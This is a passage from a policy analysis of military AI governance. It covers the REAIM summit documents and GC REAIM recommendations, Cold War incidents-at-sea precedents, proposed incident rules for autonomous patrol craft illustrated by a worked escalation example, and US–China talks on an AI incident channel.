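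The reference to life cycles makes the grouping more of a problem. *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of GC REAIM, a commission set up by the Dutch government, describes a life cycle as the progress of a capability from conception to retirement. It lists nine stages, including development, procurement, testing and use in the field. These stages work well for bias, because somebody is responsible for the data at each one. But an encounter with a rival's system is not a stage in the life of either system. Nothing had gone wrong in the life cycle of the patrol boats or the coastal battery. A developer who read the list literally would look for escalation inside the product, as they would for bias.

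Diplomats often list unlike things together in an opening paragraph without claiming that those things have a common cause. The remedies are therefore a better guide than this one list to what the diplomats meant.

Most of the domestic remedies fit the life-cycle view. States should train their personnel, keep audit trails, review weapons for legality and test each system for defined uses. Before deployment they should consider each system's "legal, humanitarian and operational risks" and the possibility of "unanticipated, emergent behaviours", and they should update the assessment as "threat landscapes evolve". A tester could use these provisions to study how a system would behave opposite a neighbour's new air-defence network, but need not do so, because the list of risks to assess omits strategic risk.

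The recommendations for joint action by states mention unintended escalation twice but never mention bias. The drafters evidently saw that escalation needed a different kind of remedy from bias, despite what they had written in the first paragraph.

### A measure that needs both sides

These joint recommendations include voluntary confidence-building measures against "misunderstanding, miscalculation, and unintended escalation". States could share information on their policies and legal reviews, hold joint seminars and table-top exercises, and visit each other's facilities. States should also consider "crisis-communication arrangements to reduce risks of potential unintended escalation". This is the clearest answer to the third question in any of the agreed texts, because a crisis line requires more than one government.

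Such a line would help more if events moved slowly. The two air-defence networks in the earlier example need 50 responses to launch all 100 drones. If each response takes a minute, an officer who telephones after ten minutes will find 21 drones in the air, and the two sides can agree to switch off both networks at once. If each response takes five seconds, all 100 drones will be in the air in a little over four minutes, perhaps before either officer has telephoned. A call would still be worthwhile, because each government could tell the other that it had not ordered the launch.

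The commitment is weak because states undertake only to consider such arrangements, and the text does not suggest who would answer a call. Elsewhere it encourages each state to appoint a national focal point, such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer", and recommends directories of contacts. These are meant for coordination and capacity-building, so a worried neighbouring state might reach an official whose job is to write guidelines.

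The table-top exercises could be more useful than they sound. Two delegations could use one to run the experiment with imaginary boats and batteries suggested earlier, which would show their officers how two cautious sets of rules can produce bad results when combined. The document does not require this kind of exercise, and a joint exercise on legal review would satisfy it equally well.

Like the earlier summit documents, the Pathways do not name a risk between opposing AI systems. They mention "misunderstanding", which can occur between two governments whose equipment is working, but they lack the Seoul document's clear separation of escalation from design flaws. The best description of the problem and the best remedy are therefore in different documents, and no sentence connects them, although the summits were close in time and had similar membership.

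### The Global Commission

The Dutch government launched the Global Commission on REAIM at the summit in The Hague. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023), the commission would clarify how to define military AI and set out the conditions for governing it effectively. Byung-se Yun of South Korea chaired it. The 17 other commissioners included Michael Horowitz, who doubts many of the warnings about AI and nuclear war, and Kenneth Payne, who later had language models lead nuclear powers in simulated crises.

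The GC REAIM report rates 12 military activities, from recruitment to cyber operations, for "systems-of-systems risk". This risk is low when an activity takes place largely in isolation and a problem stays contained. The report rates four activities as high-risk and makes them its priorities: command and communications, intelligence and surveillance, weapons and their platforms, and cyber and information operations. For example, surveillance data feeds into command systems, so an error in one can compound an error in the other.

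This is an interaction, but between parts of the same armed force, whose engineers can connect and test them. The ranking could still be a useful starting point for studying flash war, since rival systems would probably meet in the same four areas.

The commissioners observed that secrecy makes an adversary's technology both harder and more valuable to assess. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, which served as the Commission's secretariat, includes a paper by Michael Raska on "AI-driven OODA loops" among the expert papers in its list *GC REAIM Publications*. OODA stands for observe, orient, decide and act, the cycle that each side in a fight tries to complete before the other.

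The report also warns against identifying risks from what systems could "potentially do", and calls for discussion based on evidence and an understanding of technical limits. This rule is sensible in a field full of sales talk, but applied strictly it would exclude flash war, which nobody has yet observed between armed forces. A better approach would be to look for evidence on each step of the argument that flash war is a risk, since weapons that react automatically and programs that drive each other to extremes already exist.

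The Commission made five core recommendations:

1. Base the development and use of military AI on ethical principles and international law.
2. Agree, at a legally binding level, that people will control any decision to authorise the use of nuclear weapons.
3. Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility, supported by training and rigorous testing.
4. Establish a permanent dialogue among states, industry and civil society.
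5. Create a central network of experts to spread knowledge and help states build capacity.

RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) found that the Pathways included only the recommendations on law and on national policies. The participants had left out those for a nuclear agreement, a permanent dialogue and an expert network. A government can carry out most of the two included recommendations on its own, but the three omitted ones depend on other governments.

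RSIS found the omissions unsurprising because nuclear-armed states would not want conditions on how they use their arsenals and new institutions cost money. The point about money is persuasive, but the nuclear omission is harder to explain. The Commission asked for a binding agreement in its heading, but said in the explanation below that national declarations would also be enough. The Pathways omit even the non-binding sentence on the subject that the Seoul document had. Britain and France, two of the three nuclear-armed states that endorsed the Pathways, had already made such a declaration in 2022, so they are unlikely to have objected to the practice itself.

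The permanent dialogue and the expert network are more relevant to a clash between opposing AI systems. Software changes so often that rivals would need to keep discussing it, and a permanent dialogue would give them a place to do so if they attended. The Commission wanted the expert network to support confidence-building measures, and such a network could have run the missing experiment in which two independently designed systems interact.

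The commissioners presented their report at A Coruña, and HCSS (2026) described the Pathways' reference to it as a sign of the commissioners' direct contribution. The endorsers "take note" of the recommendations, which is diplomatic wording for acknowledging something without agreeing to it. But they adopted the Commission's central idea, "responsibility by design", under which developers consider law and ethics from the earliest stage of a system's life.

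The day before the summit, HCSS held a workshop on applying a RACI matrix to military AI. Managers use this chart to record who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed at each stage of a project, and it is a good way to find gaps in supervision. In the strait example, however, each navy's chart would omit the other side's engineers, who would influence the outcome as much as anyone listed.

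### Who attended and who endorsed

Counts of endorsers differ slightly because states can endorse a document after a summit ends. For The Hague, the attendance figure comes from Hoekstra's *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event* (2023), and the early count of endorsers comes from GCSP's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023). Hoekstra, then the Dutch foreign minister, put that count at more than 60. For Seoul, the attendance figure comes from Lee's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in the military*, and the count of endorsers at the close comes from the South Korean Foreign Ministry. The later counts for both summits come from the Commission. For A Coruña, the early figures come from the Reuters report in Dawn, and the later one comes from the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026).

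| Summit | Countries attending | Early count of endorsers | Later count | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 80 | 57 | 58 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, 2024 | 96 | 61 | 63 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 85 | 35 | 45 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

Several states endorsed the A Coruña document without their rivals: Pakistan without India, Ukraine without Russia, Armenia without Azerbaijan, and Japan and the Philippines without China. Twenty-four of NATO's 32 members endorsed it, but Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all border Russia, did not. Cyprus and Türkiye are the most interesting pair. Türkiye has troops in the north of the island and does not recognise the Cypriot government, and Cyprus is outside NATO, so the two have few other places to discuss how their drones should operate.

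Just Security's *Artificial Urgency* (2026) found no official statements from any government about why it did or did not endorse the Pathways, so any account of the American and Chinese decisions is an inference. The article links the absence of major powers to the more detailed and prescriptive text. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some participants were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies. Other delegates said that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate. RSIS mentions worsening relations between Washington and Beijing, and a delay of several months that reduced the process's momentum.

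China endorsed the Call to Action in 2023, but not the Blueprint in 2024 or the later Pathways. The detail of the Pathways cannot fully explain this, because China had already declined to endorse the more general Blueprint. The Blueprint's sentence on nuclear weapons cannot fully explain it either, because the Pathways have no such sentence. China may prefer another venue. South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* reported that China recommended working through the UN even when it endorsed the Call to Action.

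The US government changed between the Seoul and A Coruña summits. Two months before the 2026 summit, the new administration voted against the General Assembly's resolution on military AI out of concern about global governance. Just Security also points to a January 2026 Pentagon strategy to make the armed forces more "lethal and efficient" through AI. The Pathways are not binding, and states need to share information only where their national security allows it, so a general dislike of such agreements seems a more likely reason than an objection to any particular paragraph.

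Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described the problem to Reuters as a "prisoner's dilemma". Each government would be safer if all of them accepted restrictions, but none wants to be restricted while its adversaries are free. The dilemma applies to a limit on how many shots a weapon may fire by itself, because a rival could take advantage of that limit. It applies much less to crisis communication, because a country that installs a telephone line does not give up or slow down any weapons, and it can hang up if it thinks the other side is lying.

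### A wide subject and the missing rivals

There is a strong case in principle for discussing all military AI together, because an escalation can pass through several kinds of system. Suppose one country's automated cyber tool disables a radar while probing a network. The other country's advisory program classifies the lost signal as the start of an attack and recommends sending up armed drones, and an officer approves. A forum limited to autonomous weapons would cover at most the drones. The Seoul summit's document lists weapons, decision-support programs, cyber operations and electronic warfare together as uses that deserve attention. Companies also attend the summits, so the people who write such programs can hear about the problem.

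The record partly supports this. REAIM participants distinguished escalation from design flaws and proposed crisis communication, while the GGE did neither. But the General Assembly's resolution on military AI and the Political Declaration are just as broad, and they contain neither the distinction nor the proposal. A wide scope allows governments to discuss interaction effects but evidently doesn't ensure that they will.

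REAIM's method of agreement probably helped more. Governments that dislike a summit document can decline to endorse it, so its supporters do not have to remove every sentence that somebody opposes. The drawback is that the opponents leave. The United States and China both endorsed the Call to Action, which contained almost nothing specific. Of the two, only the United States endorsed the Blueprint, and neither endorsed the document with the crisis line. The pattern is discouraging, though three summits are too few to prove that the documents' content drove them away, particularly when so much else had changed.

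The 45 endorsers form 990 pairs of countries. Hardly any of these pairs need a crisis line for their military AI, since most are allies or are on different continents, and none includes India, China, Russia or the United States. For a flash war, it therefore matters more that both rivals are present than that the agenda is broad. Two hostile navies could make useful progress by meeting only about patrol boats. If just one of them attended a meeting about every use of AI, that meeting could offer advice but could not settle how both navies' boats would behave.

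The advice still has some value because governments can copy a measure without endorsing the document it came from. A few endorsers, such as Greece, Cyprus and Türkiye, could also try it with each other. If a crisis arrangement worked in the eastern Mediterranean, larger powers would have an example to study.

### Nairobi in 2027

In February 2026, RSIS was unsure whether there would be another summit. In June, *Kenya to host global military AI summit in 2027* (Etyang, 2026) reported that Kenya would hold the fourth, the first in Africa. *Kenya Champions Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Shape Global Security*, from Kenya's Ministry of Defence, says it will take place in Nairobi on 14 and 15 April 2027.

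Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, said the summit would focus on practical implementation, including capacity-building, institutional readiness and international cooperation. RSIS had similarly advised that a fourth summit should move away from outcome documents and work on concrete limits. Capacity-building would mainly reduce malfunctions. The organisers could also address encounters between systems that work properly by drafting a model crisis arrangement for any two neighbours to adopt. It would set out who answers, how quickly, and what each side should be ready to disclose about its own systems.

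In October 2026, ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reported that the UN was starting its own initiative on the subject, separate from REAIM. That may suit China better than the United States. Neither Nairobi nor the UN is an obvious place where both governments would be ready to discuss how their military AI systems would behave towards each other.

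## Agreements between rivals: incident rules, hotlines and the US–China talks

Rival armed forces have agreed before on how to behave when they meet, most famously at sea during the Cold War. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), American and Soviet ships bumped each other in the 1960s, planes passed dangerously close, and both sides made threatening movements. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. The navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972 at a summit in Moscow.

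### What the two navies agreed in 1972

Ships had to keep well clear of each other, stay out of the other side's formations and avoid manoeuvring in heavy traffic. Ships watching the other navy had to keep a safe distance. Crews could not practise attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at passing ships, and they had to use agreed signals to explain what they were doing, such as a code meaning that a ship was carrying out oceanographic work.

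The navies also agreed on a procedure for complaints. Each reported collisions and other incidents through naval attachés, and officers from both sides met every year to review them. People who understood ships could therefore handle complaints without turning them into diplomatic disputes. Smith writes in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that naval staffs needed only two sessions of nine days to negotiate the agreement, away from political attention.

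The evidence that the agreement prevented escalation is circumstantial, despite its good reputation. It coincided with a general thaw in relations, which gave both navies other reasons to behave better. The fact that governments kept copying it is stronger evidence, because they are unlikely to have done so if their admirals had thought it useless. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists eleven other NATO members that signed similar agreements with Moscow. In 1989 the two superpowers went further with a pact covering all their armed forces, reproduced in the United Nations' *Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities* (1990).

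The agreement did not end deliberate harassment. In April 2016 two Russian attack aircraft made low, close passes over the American destroyer *Donald Cook*, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, which also noted Russian interest in updating the agreement. A better understanding of the rules would not stop a pilot who has been ordered to buzz a ship.

The wording also assumes that people are on board, defining aircraft as manned and a warship as having a crew under naval discipline. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea and flew in front of it. CNAS (2024) pointed out that this would have violated the agreement if the drone had been crewed. The phrase "well clear" is also a problem, because a captain knows roughly what it means but a patrol boat's software needs a distance in metres. Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* describes the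 same difficulty in general maritime law, where the duties to keep a look-out and to help people in distress are hard to apply to an empty vessel.

### Proposals for autonomous craft

In 2015, Scharre asked UN delegates for "rules of the road" without specifying any. He and Horowitz proposed some in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). Besides malfunctions, they considered the risks that an autonomous craft might follow its programming correctly and still do something its commander would never have wanted, and that competing systems might create "escalatory spirals".

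Their main proposal is an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement, which would set rules for how autonomous craft behave near each other, especially at sea and in the air. States would also share information about deployments in disputed areas and consult through a military channel, perhaps with a hotline for ongoing incidents. The agreement would not need to be legally binding, but it would have to be in writing so that everyone knew what to expect.

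Horowitz and Scharre compare incident rules for autonomous systems with prize law, the old European rules on which ships a warship or privateer could attack in wartime and how it had to treat their crews and cargo. Captains at sea could not ask their governments for instructions, so the rules had to be clear before they sailed. An autonomous boat that has lost its radio link is in a similar position, and its owners may be unable to recall it even after agreeing to a ceasefire.

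A country could start on its own by announcing that its craft will fire only if fired upon. Horowitz and Scharre think the result could be stable if every country adopted this "shoot-second posture". That seems right as long as no craft fires by accident, because the posture prevents a deliberate first shot. But it wouldn't stop an exchange once a stray shot had started one. The stray shot would entitle the other side's craft to fire back, which would entitle the first craft to fire again, and the two would then behave like systems A and B in the earlier illustration.

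States could mark autonomous craft with paint, lights, flags or a radio broadcast so that opponents recognize them. An officer who saw the mark might be slower to read a sudden turn as a political message. But an owner could mark a craft falsely, and many craft switch in and out of autonomous mode. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a signal an opponent trusts but misunderstands could be as dangerous as no signal, or worse.

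Horowitz and Scharre also suggest keeping autonomous craft out of some areas, such as demilitarised zones, airliner routes and waters that two countries claim. They expect such limits to work best where both sides already accept that an area is in dispute and have some military arrangement for it. Governments are least likely to agree to these limits where they would help most, because withdrawing boats from disputed water can look like giving up the claim.

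They presented all this as material for further research, and there was little earlier work to build on. Founders Pledge gave CNAS $100,000 to study whether an incidents agreement was feasible, according to the charity's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*. One participant in a workshop for the project believed that people had spent more hours on the subject that day than in all previous years. Diplomats had often mentioned confidence-building, though, and UNIDIR (2024) noted that it was on the GGE's timetable for March 2024. That month, CNAS (2024) released a report by Tom Shugart on uncrewed craft in the Indo-Pacific. CNAS was still asking basic questions, such as how craft should signal their level of autonomy and how states might share the results of near-accidents.

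### One encounter under such rules

Suppose a northern and a southern navy each keep an uncrewed patrol boat in a disputed strait. Both boats can travel at 20 metres per second, about 40 knots, and their guns reach 2 kilometres. The southern boat points its targeting radar at any armed vessel within 3 kilometres and fires at any that comes within 1 kilometre. The northern boat heads towards the source of any targeting radar signal to identify it.

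The boats pass 2.8 kilometres apart. The southern boat turns on its radar, and the northern boat turns towards it. If the southern boat holds its position, the northern one covers the 1.8 kilometres to the firing line in 90 seconds. The southern boat fires and the northern boat fires back, though neither has malfunctioned.

Now suppose the two navies have agreed on three rules:

- **Signal:** no boat points a targeting radar at the other side's vessels.
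- **Distance:** boats stay 2 kilometres apart, and any that find themselves closer turn away.
- **Pause:** a boat under fire turns away and holds its own fire for ten seconds. It may shoot back only if the shooting is still going on.

The signal rule prevents this escalation by keeping the southern boat on its ordinary navigation radar, which gives the northern boat no reason to change course. If the southern boat uses its targeting radar anyway, the distance rule makes the northern boat turn away when it reaches the 2-kilometre limit after 40 seconds, one kilometre short of the point at which the southern boat would fire.

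The pause is for cases where both earlier rules fail. Suppose a steering fault carries the northern boat to within 900 metres, and the southern boat opens fire. Both boats turn away. Ignoring the time they take to turn, the gap grows by 40 metres per second, so after less than three seconds the northern boat is more than a kilometre away and the southern boat stops shooting. The shooting has ended before the northern boat's ten-second pause is over, so it doesn't fire back. Without the pause, it would have fired back almost at once, and every later shot by either boat could have counted as self-defence.

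The southern navy might also cheat:

| Rule it breaks | What happens | What the northern navy loses |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | The northern boat approaches, then turns away at 2 km | Very little |
| Distance | The southern boat closes to 1.5 km and the northern boat has to leave | Its patrol area, a little at a time |
| Pause and distance | The southern boat chases the northern one and keeps firing | Ten seconds of unanswered fire, and possibly the boat |

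The distance rule is the most tempting to abuse, because a navy could clear a rival out of disputed water by steering at boats it knows must turn away. To prevent this, the negotiators could require only the boat that closed the gap to turn away, since both sides' radar tracks would normally show which one it was.

The ten-second pause is a compromise. A one-minute pause would absorb longer accidents, but it would also let a side that broke the agreement fire for a minute without reply. Waiting ten seconds is tolerable when the target is an uncrewed boat, but not when a missile is approaching a destroyer with 300 sailors aboard, so an agreement of this kind would have to exclude automatic missile defences such as the Phalanx.

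The northern navy could have programmed its boat to turn away at 2 kilometres without any agreement. But it could not have known that 2 kilometres was enough, because only the southern navy knew that its own boat fired at 1 kilometre. Much of the value of a two-sided rule comes from sharing that distance, which the southern navy can do without revealing any software.

### Checking behaviour instead of code

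Rules about conduct are also the best reply to the objection that nobody can verify software. States will keep their programs secret, but Horowitz and Scharre point out that other countries can still see how a craft behaves. Any nearby ship can measure how close a boat came and detect whether it used its targeting radar. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that a complete ban on military AI is unlikely but that limits on particular uses may be possible.

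Rivals can observe how each other's boats behave only in situations that have occurred. Patrols would test the signal and distance rules every week but the pause only when somebody fired, so a navy could comply for years without anyone learning whether its boats would hold back. A software update could also change a boat's behavior overnight. Rivals could promise to announce any change in the distance at which their craft react, but each side would largely have to trust the other.

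The rules that are easiest to check also apply earliest in an encounter and do the least harm if the other side cheats, so they are a good place for negotiators to start. Lawfare notes that lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence, and easier still when there is no rule that other states could use to name and shame the liar.

A government may still break a rule that puts it at too great a disadvantage. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of submarines in the First World War. Prize law required them to surface before dealing with merchant ships, which exposed them to attack, and the result was unrestricted submarine warfare. Horowitz and Scharre would prefer rules that hurt whoever breaks them. An army that kills soldiers who surrender, for example, gives its enemies reason to fight to the end. The signal rule works this way to a small degree, because a navy that keeps switching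 on its targeting radars lets its rival record and study them. Breaking the pause would not hurt the violator in this way, which is another reason to keep it short.

It is harder to judge whether such rules would survive a serious crisis. War on the Rocks reported that in scenario exercises, confidence-building measures looked likely to be ineffective in a full-blown crisis, although uncrewed systems might then have a steadying effect. Agreements covering the Himalayan border between India and China are a more hopeful example. They did not prevent deadly fighting in 2020, but the soldiers mostly kept to the rule against using firearms, and Horowitz and Scharre think this probably reduced the number of deaths. Patrol rules would be easier to uphold, since they would matter most before either government had decided to fight.

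### The United States and China

The United States and China already have rules for crewed forces. FAS records a January 1998 agreement on consultations about maritime safety, and the two governments added a memorandum on encounters at sea and in the air in 2014. Incidents have continued, probably in part because the United States wants to patrol safely near the Chinese coast while China wants the patrols to stop, and rules that make the patrols safer also make them easier to continue. An exchange of fire between robots that neither government ordered is a better subject for agreement, because neither gains from it. In 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, recommended confidence-building measures that would include military AI, and cited the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea as a model.

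The first US–China result on AI came in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A year later, the UN General Assembly demanded the same of all nuclear powers. Horowitz treats the Biden–Xi statement as a sign of shared interest. It did not cover conventional weapons, and each side could keep its promise without the other's cooperation.

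In CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler proposed extending the talks to those weapons. They asked, among other things, what happens when one country's autonomous drone ship collides with another's. Sceptics feared that an agreement would bind the United States more than China, which has a poor record on a 2015 cybersecurity deal. Stokes and Remler replied that American diplomats could rely on an established policy. Their reply, made in May, became weaker in June when Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite its directive. A better answer is to choose rules that let the United States use its own ships to check China's compliance.

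Trump visited Beijing in May, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the two governments would hold talks on AI. Pete Hegseth, the American secretary of war, said he wanted guardrails but also wanted to "maintain an advantage" (Mitchell, *Hegseth*, 2026). In December 2025, his department had told Chinese officers that it supported a wider range of contacts between the two armed forces, partly to calm crises (Department of War).

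*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the first dialogue took place just before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. The White House then announced further meetings and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a nearly identical Chinese statement, which uses "AI" instead. Both governments had therefore committed in writing to the channel, which requires both to take part.

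The two governments had not settled what the channel was for. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. In November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described a channel still in development, for serious incidents involving each country's AI models. That description seems to fit a model escaping control better than a clash between patrol boats. The boats in the strait follow a few fixed rules and might contain nothing that either government would call an AI model.

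Who runs the channel also matters. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pressed for it in the pre-summit talks, whereas in 1972 naval officers negotiated with naval officers. A report of shooting at sea would have to get from the fleet to whoever runs the line, and the other side would have to answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for establishing regular contact before an emergency.

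Even a hotline that someone always answers would be too slow to prevent the first shots, which came after 90 seconds in the strait. Brookings distinguishes measures that make an AI-powered military crisis less likely from measures that limit its consequences, and a hotline mostly limits the consequences. It could also help prevent a crisis if officers used it early, for example to say that boats will patrol an area from Monday and will react to anything within 3 kilometres. During an encounter, the boats could exchange coded radio signals, as American and Soviet ships did. Software can read such signals at once, but the navies would need a way to detect forgeries.

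Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that, in China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent said more specifically that people should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. A week later, neither side had explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

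Bessent also gave a narrower version in the same interview, in which "no major military operation" should begin without a person. Neither navy is likely to accept the broad version, because it would forbid a Phalanx from firing automatically at a missile. The narrower version would allow everything that happened in the strait, because nobody would call a burst from a patrol boat a major operation. Many such bursts could grow into a flash war without anyone launching an operation. The narrower promise would still help afterwards, when the two governments had to decide whether to send in larger forces.

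The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariff cuts and a trade truce still unsettled. Their naval staffs could start work on a separation distance for uncrewed vessels before then. The officers who negotiated the 1972 agreement finished in eighteen days of meetings.
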